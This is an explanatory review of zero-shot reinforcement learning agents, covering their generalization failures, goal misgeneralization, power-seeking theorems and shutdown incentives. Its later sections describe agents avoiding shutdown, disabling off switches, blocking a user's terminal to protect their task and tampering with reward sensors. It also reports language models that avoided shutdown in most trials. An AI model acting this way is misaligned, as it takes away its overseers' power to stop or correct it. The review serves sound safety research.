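With one fixed shuffle, the zero-shot agents adapted to new rewards, and their performance held up as the number of rewards in the test grew. Even the "training" rewards were new to them, because their training ignored rewards. But their performance collapsed once training included several shuffles. In contrast, the meta-learner overfitted when it trained on few tasks. It improved as Grigsby and colleagues added environments or rewards, but it generalized well only after training on a diverse mixture of both.

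ColorGrid is an extreme test because the agent must know the shuffle to predict where it will appear to be after leaving a cell. Grigsby and colleagues restored much of the zero-shot agents' ability to adapt with a remedy similar to Belief-FB. They added a network that reads the agent's recent history and summarizes the environment. It learns by inferring which action led from one state to the next and by predicting features of the next state. Given this summary, the agent did better on new tasks as the number of training tasks grew.

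### A humanoid in wind and altered gravity

Grigsby and colleagues also trained agents to control a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid in varying wind and at 0.8 to 1.2 times normal gravity. Each agent had to follow movements from 4.6 hours of recordings. The table gives two measures of how far each agent deviated from those movements, so lower is better.

| Training | Joint position error, familiar conditions | Velocity error, familiar conditions | Joint position error, unfamiliar conditions | Velocity error, unfamiliar conditions |
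|---|---|---|---|---|
| No variation in wind or gravity | 117.2 | 1.64 | 194.7 | 2.81 |
| Varied wind and gravity | 132.7 | 1.77 | 151.6 | 2.13 |
| Varied, with a summary trained to predict states | 125.3 | 1.73 | 149.3 | 2.09 |
| Varied, with a summary trained to predict features | 121.5 | 1.68 | 145.9 | 2.06 |

Measures of acceleration and overall mismatch rank the agents in the same order. In familiar conditions, the agent trained on varied wind and gravity had a 13% larger position error than the one trained without variation. The better environment summary removed about 72% of that difference. In unfamiliar conditions, varied training reduced the error from 194.7 to 151.6, and the summary reduced it only a little further. Training on several environments thus made this agent less precise but more robust, whereas it made the ColorGrid agent almost useless.

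In one example, while getting up from the ground, an agent trained on varied conditions moved as if there were wind from a particular direction. It lost its balance and followed the recording badly.

### A hybrid of zero-shot and supervised training

Grigsby and colleagues then combined the two approaches in *MetaBFM*. Its policy learns to maximize

(1 − α)*Q*<sub>*z*</sub> + α*Q*<sub>R</sub>,

where *Q*<sub>*z*</sub> is the value of an action under the task vector's reward. *Q*<sub>R</sub> is its value under a second reward, which consists of (1 − β) times a bonus for exploring and β times the supervised reward for the training task. Training varies α and β, and both are inputs to the policy, so a user can choose them at test time. If both are 0, the agent pursues the inferred reward like an ordinary zero-shot agent. If both are 1, it behaves like a supervised meta-learner. With α at 1 and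 β at 0, it explores.

In a navigation task with hidden winds and hidden goals, no training goal lay in the upper left quarter. MetaBFM in zero-shot mode did significantly better on goals there than the supervised meta-learner. MetaBFM kept improving for more than 20 episodes, although each sequence of attempts in training had lasted only three episodes.

A test with a two-legged walker also changed both the environment and the reward. The agents trained on 10,000 bodies with different proportions, joints and friction, but their only supervised reward was for walking forwards. On new bodies, MetaBFM's supervised mode walked about as well as the meta-learner, while its zero-shot mode walked noticeably worse. When the reward was for walking backwards, crouching or walking in a crouch, the meta-learner failed to follow it, but the zero-shot mode kept improving with experience. This supports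 defenders of zero-shot training, because practice with many made-up rewards helped the agent pursue goals that its supervised training had never rewarded, even in a body it had never controlled.

With a robot arm, MetaBFM roughly matched the meta-learner on 45 training tasks but failed on five held-out tasks in both modes. In zero-shot mode it learned to reach hidden targets in all 50 environments, but Grigsby and colleagues had chosen targets near places it had visited while exploring. They ran this experiment only once because of its cost. They also acknowledge that someone has to choose α and β when using the agent. A user who chose the supervised mode for an unfamiliar goal could make the agent revert to its training behaviour.

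### Poor data and incomplete observations

Missing data can also make *F* inaccurate, even when the environment stays the same. During training, the policy may choose an action missing from the data. If *F* overestimates that action, nothing in the data corrects the error, and later updates spread it. In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Scott Jeen found that FB's predicted values rose as the datasets became smaller and less varied, even though the resulting policies earned little reward.

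One maze experiment used data with every leftward action removed. The remaining data still contained enough information to reach two targets, but FB reached neither. A variant that penalizes high values for actions missing from the data reached both. On datasets of 100,000 transitions, this variant scored 148 overall and FB scored 99. On the full datasets, the scores were 267 and 256, so the penalty mattered much less when data were plentiful.

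Jeen also tested agents that could not observe the full state. He added noise to the observations or sometimes replaced them with zeros, and in five of six tests FB earned less than half the reward of an agent with complete observations. He distinguishes two causes. If *F* and the policy receive noisy observations, the agent misidentifies its state and chooses poor actions. If *B* receives them, the agent misidentifies the task because it cannot reliably tell which states the user rewarded.

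Misidentifying the task is closer to goal misgeneralization, because an agent that sees its own state clearly could move skilfully towards the wrong place. Jeen reports that rewards fell when only *B* received noisy observations, but does not report where the agents went.

Giving the agent a memory of its last 32 observations and actions usually helped. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (Jeen, Bewley and Cullen, 2025) also reports that memory improves performance when an agent only partly observes states, rewards or a change in the environment.

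One of the thesis's experiments suggests that FB doesn't always collapse when it trains on several environments. Jeen trained agents on bodies with 0.5 and 1.5 times the usual mass and damping. When tested at the usual values, FB without memory matched a reference agent on two of three bodies. At twice the usual values, it did worse than the reference agent on all three. Averaging seems to do more harm when environments require different actions in states that look the same. For example, an agent may only need to push harder to move a heavier leg, but it has to turn around if a door is locked.

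### Wrong beliefs and wrong goals

Most of these failures look like capability failures. An agent that falls over or gets stuck against a wall isn't competently pursuing anything, and an average of behaviours suited to different environments doesn't necessarily serve any goal.

The agent at the locked door is harder to classify. It always heads for the left door, so an observer could predict its behaviour by assuming that its goal is to be at that door. Unlocking the door could test this assumption. An agent with that goal would stop at the door, but this one goes through and stays in the room with the reward. If the user moves the reward elsewhere, the agent goes elsewhere too. It has the correct goal but is mistaken about which door opens.

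Searching for a better task vector could mislead researchers here. When the left door is locked, a vector for reaching the right door might get the agent into the room, and researchers could conclude that the agent's original internal goal was wrong. They should therefore first check the reconstructed reward, which matches the user's reward in this example.

Agents improved greatly when they received a summary of their environment but no extra information about the reward, which also suggests that the main problem was a wrong model of the environment. Bobrin and colleagues' plots fit this explanation too, because they show FB's policy in the four rooms trying to move through walls. Neither result is conclusive, since adding a summary meant training new networks, which may also have changed how the agents represented rewards.

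A more direct measurement would score each path twice, once under the user's reward and once under the reconstructed reward. Suppose the user's best cell in ColorGrid gives 4 per step, but the reconstructed reward is highest at a cell that gives −2. An agent that went straight to that cell and stayed there would score close to the maximum under the reconstructed reward and very badly under the user's. An agent that wandered would score poorly under both. If the first agent had chosen the correct cell in its training environment, its failure would be goal misgeneralization by Langosco and colleagues' definition. The agent might also pursue a goal that the reconstructed reward does not capture, so researchers would need to test other candidate goals against its path.

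None of these papers reports such a measurement. Grigsby and colleagues measured total reward and errors in following movements, Bobrin and colleagues measured success and total reward, and Jeen measured total reward. These measurements show how far an agent fell short of the user's request, but not whether it was pursuing a different goal.

The most likely case of goal misgeneralization in these experiments is the supervised meta-learner that had practised only walking forwards. When the task is to walk backwards, a walker gets no reward for walking forwards at one metre per second, and half the maximum for standing still and upright. A fallen agent would also score close to zero, so readers cannot tell from the score alone whether the agent fell or kept walking forwards, but they could tell from a record of its height and speed.

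## Instrumental drives common to most rewards

Even if a zero-shot agent infers every reward correctly and acts in the environment where it trained, its policies for different rewards may share some tendencies. A robot that carries boxes, waters plants or guards a door does each job better if nobody switches it off. A tendency that helps with most goals, such as avoiding being switched off, is called an *instrumental drive*. Training on more rewards doesn't obviously remove such drives, because they help with most of the training rewards too.

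### Why most rewards favour keeping options open

Suppose an agent stands at a fork. One path leads to permanent shutdown, and the other leads to three rooms, one of which the agent can enter and stay in permanently. We draw a reward per step for each of the four lasting outcomes, including shutdown, independently from the same distribution. If the discount factor is close to 1, the steps on the way hardly matter, so the best policy is to go to the outcome with the highest reward. Each outcome is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is best for a quarter of reward functions and avoiding it is best for the rest. With 99 rooms, avoiding shutdown is best for 99% of reward functions.

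The result depends on a long horizon. An agent with a discount factor near 0 compares only the rewards of the two possible next states, shutdown and the corridor. If the corridor's reward is drawn from the same distribution as shutdown's, the agent is equally likely to prefer either.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a more general result that doesn't require random rewards. The proof takes any reward function and considers every way of reassigning its rewards to different states. Suppose shutdown has a reward of 10 and the rooms have 5, 3 and 0. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of the 24 ways to assign these numbers to the four outcomes. In the other 18, the agent should go to a room.

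Their main theorem concerns agents that maximize average reward per step over unlimited time. It applies when one set of lasting outcomes contains a copy of another and the remaining outcomes share no states with either set. A set contains a copy of a smaller one if swapping pairs of states turns the smaller set into part of the larger one. Under these conditions, if any reward function's values are reassigned among the states, at least half of the reassignments that favour one set over the other favour the larger set. Optimal policies therefore tend to avoid shutdown if the agent can reach at least two other states where it could stay. A related theorem holds for every discount factor, but it requires a stricter symmetry that few environments have.

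They also define the *power* of a state as the reward an agent can expect to collect from there, averaged over reward functions:

power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over *r* of [*V*\*<sub>*r*</sub>(*s*) − *r*(*s*)].

Here *V*\*<sub>*r*</sub>(*s*) is the highest total discounted reward available from *s*. Subtracting *r*(*s*) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer influence, and the factor in front converts the total into a reward per step. If each reward in the example is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 0.5, the average of one draw, and the corridor has a power of 0.75, the average of the highest of three draws.

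The theorems cover only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent fully observes. Turner and colleagues also describe an environment in which seeking the states with the most power is suboptimal for most rewards because it is a detour. By "most," they mean most of the ways to reassign rewards among states, all counted equally, but designers don't choose rewards that way.

### Whether a zero-shot agent is retargetable

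*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the result to agents that aren't optimal. It covers any procedure that takes a parameter, such as a reward function, and chooses an outcome. The procedure is *retargetable* from a set of outcomes *A* to a set *B* if some fixed rearrangement of the parameter reverses every choice of *A* over *B*. If *n* rearrangements do this and never produce the same parameter twice, then at least *n* times as many versions of each parameter lead to *B* as to *A*. At the fork, swapping shutdown's reward with any of the three rooms' rewards reverses a choice of shutdown, so *n* is 3 and the ratio is 18 to 6.

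A procedure is not retargetable if it always chooses shutdown regardless of its parameter, or if it lacks the skill to reach the alternatives. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, an arcade game in which rewards are rare. The DQN algorithm never learns to leave the first room, so no choice of reward could send it elsewhere. They argue that Go-Explore, which explores much better, is more retargetable, and speculate that better algorithms in general will be too.

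They do not discuss zero-shot agents, but such agents seem to fit the definition unusually well, since they are designed to take any reward as a parameter. At the fork, an agent with exact training and a separate feature for each outcome is retargetable from shutdown to all three rooms. With fewer features, changing the task vector may not produce the necessary swaps. Suppose the agent has a single feature, with values of 1, 0 and −1 in the three rooms.

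| Feature value at shutdown | Best outcome with a positive weight | Best outcome with a negative weight | Share of task vectors that favour shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Shutdown | Third room | Half |
| 0.5 | First room | Third room | None |

The agent in the second row never shuts down when given a nonzero task vector. For example, if a user rewards only shutdown and the four outcomes are equally common in the data, the best-fitting weight is 0.22 and the agent goes to the first room. The share of tasks that favour shutdown therefore depends on the features as well as the number of outcomes.

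Training on random rewards doesn't cancel the advantage of staying operational, even if each destination's reward averages zero across tasks, because an agent that knows its reward can pick the best destination available. If the rewards at the fork are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, each room averages 0, but the best of the three averages about 0.85. Entering the corridor is therefore worth about 0.85 per step on average, while shutdown is worth 0.

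### Reaching goals and empowerment

Information theory provides another link between training on many goals and seeking power. *Empowerment* is the most information that an agent's actions can carry about future states. At the fork, the agent can bring about four outcomes, so its empowerment is log<sub>2</sub> 4 = 2 bits. In the corridor it is log<sub>2</sub> 3, or about 1.58 bits, and after shutdown it is 0.

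Choi, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Variational Empowerment as Representation Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show that an agent that learns to reach goals also raises a lower bound on a closely related quantity. Let *z* be a randomly drawn goal and *s* a state that the agent visits while pursuing it. The information between them is

*I*(*s*; *z*) = average of [log *p*(*z* | *s*) − log *p*(*z*)],

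where *p*(*z*) is the probability of drawing the goal and *p*(*z* | *s*) is its probability given the state. The information is large if someone who sees the state can tell which goal the agent was pursuing. For example, an agent that always reaches whichever of eight targets it is given provides 3 bits, and one that gets stuck in the same place every time provides none.

The exact *p*(*z* | *s*) is hard to compute, but we can replace it with any guess *q*(*z* | *s*). An inaccurate guess can only lower the average, so

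*I*(*s*; *z*) ≥ average of [log *q*(*z* | *s*) − log *p*(*z*)].

Now suppose the goals are themselves states, and let *q* be a bell curve centred on the state the agent is in, with a fixed spread σ. The logarithm of a bell curve is a constant minus the squared distance from its centre, divided by 2σ². The policy doesn't affect *p*(*z*), so that term is constant too, and

*I*(*s*; *z*) ≥ constant − average of ‖*z* − *s*‖² / (2σ²).

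An agent that learns to get closer to its goals therefore raises the bound. Choi and colleagues call this bound "very loose", because the guess is fixed in advance regardless of what the agent does.

The same derivation works for some rewards that are weighted sums of features. Suppose all feature lists and task vectors have length 1, and let *q* be proportional to exp(κ φ(*s*)·*z*) for a fixed κ > 0. Up to constants, the logarithm of *q* is then the reward that the policy with label *z* is trained to maximize, so improving the policies again raises the bound. Choi and colleagues list VISR as such a method, and Ollivier found VISR almost identical to training for white-noise rewards. At least one way of training on random rewards therefore also maximizes a bound on the information between tasks and states. FB policies maximize a similar weighted sum, but the connection is weaker because FB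 learns its features through a different objective.

### A set of policies and a single policy

This information describes a whole set of policies and doesn't imply that any one of them seeks power. At the fork, four policies that each lead to a different outcome provide the full 2 bits, but one of them shuts the agent down immediately. If the agent avoided shutdown for every task, the information would fall to 1.58 bits. Maximizing information across tasks therefore favours including a policy that accepts shutdown. By contrast, an agent whose only reward was its own future empowerment would always avoid shutdown.

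Power in Turner and colleagues' sense is also an average over rewards. Maximizing it would be sensible for an agent that has to act before it learns its reward. With uniform rewards, a robot could expect 0.75 per step if it waited in the corridor for its next request, and 0.5 if it shut down. But a zero-shot agent doesn't plan for its next request. It maximizes the reward reconstructed from its current task vector as if that vector would never change. If the supplied reward favours shutdown and training is exact, the agent shuts down, however many other rewards favour a room.

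Training for information can still give every policy the same bias. Choi and colleagues tested a variant in which the agent learned a separate spread for each direction of movement, while random gusts of wind disturbed one of the two directions. The agent learned a spread of 0.368 for the calm direction and 1.648 for the windy one. Their formula divides each error by the spread, so it penalized an error in the calm direction about 4.5 times as much as an equal error in the windy one, whatever the target. This helps the agent concentrate on what it can control, but a user who cares equally about both directions gets a different goal from the one they asked for.

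High information also doesn't show that an agent does what its user wants. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) study a person who pursues a goal with help from an assistant that doesn't know the goal. They define *goal revelation* as the information between the person's goal and the resulting path. They prove that goal revelation cannot exceed the person's empowerment, and that a high probability of achieving every goal guarantees a minimum amount of it.

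The converse fails. In one of their examples, the person has two equally likely goals and achieves whichever one they pursue 90% of the time. The other 10% of attempts end in a failure that looks the same for both goals. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits. Now rewire the controls so that pursuing either goal has the result that pursuing the other used to have. An observer who knows about the rewiring learns exactly as much as before, so goal revelation is still 0.9 bits, but the person never achieves their goal. (The paper discloses that a language model carried out its derivations, but this result is easy to check by hand.)

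Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that relabelling is harmless when an agent invents its own goals, because the labels then have no meaning outside the agent. They do not discuss zero-shot agents, so applying their result to these agents is an inference. During training, a zero-shot agent's random task vectors are also its own, but in use, reward inference attaches each vector to something a user wants, so the labels matter. Suppose somebody moves the contents of the three rooms after training, so that a request for the first leads to the second, a request for the second to the third, and a request for the third to the first. The paths still identify the requests perfectly and provide 1.58 bits, but the agent fails every request. Researchers therefore cannot rely on a high information score alone and have to check whether each request gets the result its user intended.

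Empowerment can be even less informative. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe an assistant that can give a person either seven irrelevant switches or the controls that four possible goals depend on. Over three steps, the person's empowerment is 9 bits with the switches, which can't achieve any of the goals, and 3.7 bits with the relevant controls, which can achieve all four.

### Whether avoiding shutdown is goal misgeneralization

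If an agent is rewarded for being in a particular room and avoids shutdown because this earns it more reward, it has not misgeneralized its goal by Langosco and colleagues' definition. If its user wanted it to accept shutdown, the mistake was in the reward, which didn't reflect this. In Shah and colleagues' terms, the feedback was incorrect.

This may not help a user who can't stop the robot. Users rarely list everything they care about, and an omission is more dangerous if most rewards lead to the same unwanted behaviour. This is a fair objection to relying on zero-shot agents, but it doesn't contradict the narrower claim that a correct reward would remove the drive.

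An agent would show goal misgeneralization if it competently avoided shutdown in a new environment even though the supplied reward was correct and favoured shutdown. Features could cause this, as in the second row of the table, although that would be a capability failure under Shah and colleagues' definition. Practice could also cause it. If three-quarters of practice tasks favour the corridor, a policy network with limited capacity might also enter it for some task vectors that favour shutdown. This is a conjecture, but researchers could test it by giving a trained agent many random rewards in a small environment. If the agent avoided shutdown for 90% of them, and the optimal policy did so for only 75%, the supplied rewards would not explain the difference. The researchers would then have to check whether the agent was competently pursuing another outcome or had just failed to find the way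 to shutdown.

### Penalties for resisting shutdown

A user can try to remove the drive by penalizing interference with the off switch, as long as the agent's features can express the penalty. Suppose a job gives a reward of 1 per step, shutdown gives 0, and γ is 0.99. Continuing the job is then worth 100. If disabling the switch has no other effect on the agent's reward, a one-time penalty of 50 leaves it with 50, so it disables the switch. A penalty of 150 would stop it, but not if the job gave 2 per step, because continuing would then be worth 200. The user has to know how much reward the agent would lose by being shut down, and has to penalize every way of interfering.

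Rewarding shutdown is also hard to get right. If shutdown has a reward of 2 per step in the first example, the agent shuts itself down instead of doing the job. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses a theorem by Elliott Thornley that generalizes this point. Under six assumptions, an agent will try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what will happen without a press, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what will happen after one. One assumption is that the agent cares only about the results, not about whether it has interfered with the button. A penalty for interference makes that assumption false, so a large enough penalty avoids the theorem's conclusion.

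Thorstad also describes an alternative that Cullen and colleagues tested on reinforcement learning agents in small grids. The agents collected coins and could press a button that delayed their shutdown. With an ordinary reward, agents often learn to press the button to collect more coins. Cullen and colleagues instead used a reward that trained agents to choose at random between shorter and longer episodes, and to collect as many coins as possible in whichever they chose. The agents came close to doing both. Thorstad objects that the agents gave up coins, and that this loss grows if the longer episodes contain more coins.

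A zero-shot agent's user could not request this behaviour with an ordinary reward. Any reward that depends only on states has at least one deterministic optimal policy, so random choice can at best tie with it. Designers could add an objective for this behaviour in training, as Li and colleagues did with their penalties, but the agent would then no longer pursue only the reward its user supplies.

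### When the agent can affect its reward

So far, the agent has had no influence over the reward it receives. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt et al., 2019) studies agents that can change their own reward function or interfere with the information it uses. In one solution the paper covers, the agent judges possible futures by its current reward function, so it gains nothing by switching to an easier one. But if it foresees that someone else might change its reward function, it may try to prevent the change, because its future self would otherwise stop pursuing the current reward.

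FB agents appear to avoid the second problem because each training update predicts the future assuming that the agent will follow the same task vector at every later step. Suppose the agent is in the hallway, γ is 0.9, and its task gives a reward of 1 per step in the first room. The user plans to move the reward to another room after four steps, and the agent could prevent this by using one step to block the user's terminal.

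| Agent | Value of entering the room directly | Value of blocking the terminal first | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresees the change of task | 3.44 | 9 | Blocks the terminal |
| Assumes that its task vector will not change | 10 | 9 | Enters the room |

The FB agent is the one in the second row, so it would not give up even one step to protect its task. This follows from the training procedure, but nobody appears to have tested it. The agent might still resist being switched off, because that is an event in the environment, and *F* can learn from the data that shutdown ends the agent's access to the rooms. An agent that saw requests change during training, and received the current request as part of its state, could learn to predict such changes and might then act to protect its task.

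An agent that infers its reward from the rewards it receives can also be misled by false readings from its reward sensor. Suppose a faulty switch makes the sensor read 10, when no real task gives more than 1. The optimistic method of Rupf and colleagues sends the agent to unfamiliar places, so it may eventually find the switch. If the agent's features describe the switch, it will infer that being at the switch is worth 10 and stay there. This is reward tampering rather than goal misgeneralization, because the agent has correctly fitted reward labels that are wrong.

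Clark (2026) argues more generally in *The Veto Variable* that people's power to override an agent lowers the expected success of almost any goal the agent regards as settled. Clark says this gives the agent an incentive to weaken that power only if it has a way to do so that gains more than it loses. An agent that is uncertain about its goal, and treats an override as evidence that it was wrong, may prefer to accept the override. The standard zero-shot framework treats the reward as fully known, so its agents lack this reason to accept an override. But Clark's argument also requires the agent to reason about being overridden, which an FB agent doesn't do when the override only changes its task vector.

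### Disputed assumptions about trained agents

Theorems that count reward functions don't show which goals an agent will learn. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramár address this for agents trained on a single reward. They assume that the agent learns one of the rewards in its training-compatible goal set, with equal probability for each. They then place the agent in a new situation where it can't reach any state it visited in training, and where one action shuts it down. Training doesn't constrain the rewards of the new states, so swapping the rewards of two of these states produces another goal that is equally compatible with training.

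In their model, the agent visits the shutdown state only once but can return to some other states repeatedly. One of these alternatives counts if the agent's discounted number of visits to it can exceed one. At γ = 0.9, this includes any state that the agent can reach within 22 steps and then stay in. If *n* alternatives count, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the compatible goals that favour one choice over the other favour avoiding shutdown, so three alternatives again give three-quarters. The proof also assumes that no reward is negative. If the new states could carry penalties, shutdown might be the best way to escape them.

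A zero-shot agent doesn't learn a single goal in training, so the proof doesn't apply directly. A similar argument would have to assume that the agent's features are arbitrary in unfamiliar states, so that the reconstructed reward there is unrelated to the one supplied.

Thorstad disputes the assumption that all compatible goals are equally likely. He argues that neural networks learn features that carry over to new situations, so a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. Brown and Young's results with maze agents partly support him. The agents had consistent preferences in untrained situations, but not ones that the designers had selected. This is evidence against the assumption, but it doesn't show that agents will generalize as their designers hope.

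The step from avoiding shutdown to catastrophe is also disputed, since an agent that enters a room instead of shutting down need not harm anyone. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) centers on the distinction between three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank, because he has other values too. Turner and colleagues prove results about keeping options open, but only conjecture that agents will accumulate resources at others' expense.

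The point about other values applies less to a zero-shot agent. Thorstad's examples of systems that balance several values are mostly language models, which learned from vast amounts of human writing. An FB agent has only the values in its reconstructed reward, plus any that its designers added in training. If the user's reward doesn't depend on what happens to people, the agent has no reason to avoid harming them.

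Thorstad also questions what it means to count outcomes. Suppose designers replace shutdown with "Dreamland", a large group of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. With 12 Dreamland states and three rooms, 80% of independent random rewards favour entering Dreamland. If designers could make agents harmless so easily, Thorstad argues, the danger would not be lasting. But if a sensible agent would treat all the Dreamland states as one, the number of states is a poor guide to its behaviour. For a zero-shot agent, the features determine which case applies. If all 12 states have the same features, they have the same reconstructed reward and count as one outcome. With independent features for that outcome and each room, the share falls back to 25%.

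Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on its actual values, so it doesn't matter what it would do if those values were rearranged. This is more convincing for an agent with one fixed goal than for a zero-shot agent, whose user can supply the rearranged reward later and have the same networks follow it. For zero-shot agents, the theorems describe a range of behaviour that users can get, though users won't choose rewards at random.

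The numbers also depend on how rewards are distributed. The three-quarters figure in the fork example comes from drawing the rewards for shutdown and each of three rooms independently from the same distribution, and other assumptions can give a much smaller share. Clark reports that the philosopher Dmitri Gallow analysed agents with randomly selected desires and found some bias towards keeping options open, but concluded that we shouldn't think such an agent more likely than not to promote its own survival.

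### Measurements of power-seeking

There is little direct evidence from trained agents. Clark cites POWERplay, a 2022 software toolkit that measures incentives to seek power in grid worlds, including ones with several agents. Measuring these incentives doesn't show whether a trained agent acts on them. Cullen and colleagues came closer by training agents that could delay their own shutdown, but each agent had a reward fixed before training.

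Language models receive their tasks in words, and Thorstad describes a test of shutdown avoidance in 13 of them. Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave each model a series of maths problems and told it partway through that requesting the next one would shut it down. Three models from 2025 (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) avoided shutdown in 88 to 95% of attempts. When the instructions also told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that three leading models always complied once the instructions explained how to do so. The behaviour of o3 and GPT-5 seems to have come mostly from incomplete instructions, but this explanation fits Grok 4's results less well.

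The nearest example in a zero-shot agent is much milder. Li and colleagues pulled their humanoid robot to the ground, and it got up again. A robot on the ground can't perform most standing or walking tasks, so getting up is useful for many rewards. But the fixed rewards and penalties in its training could also explain the behaviour.
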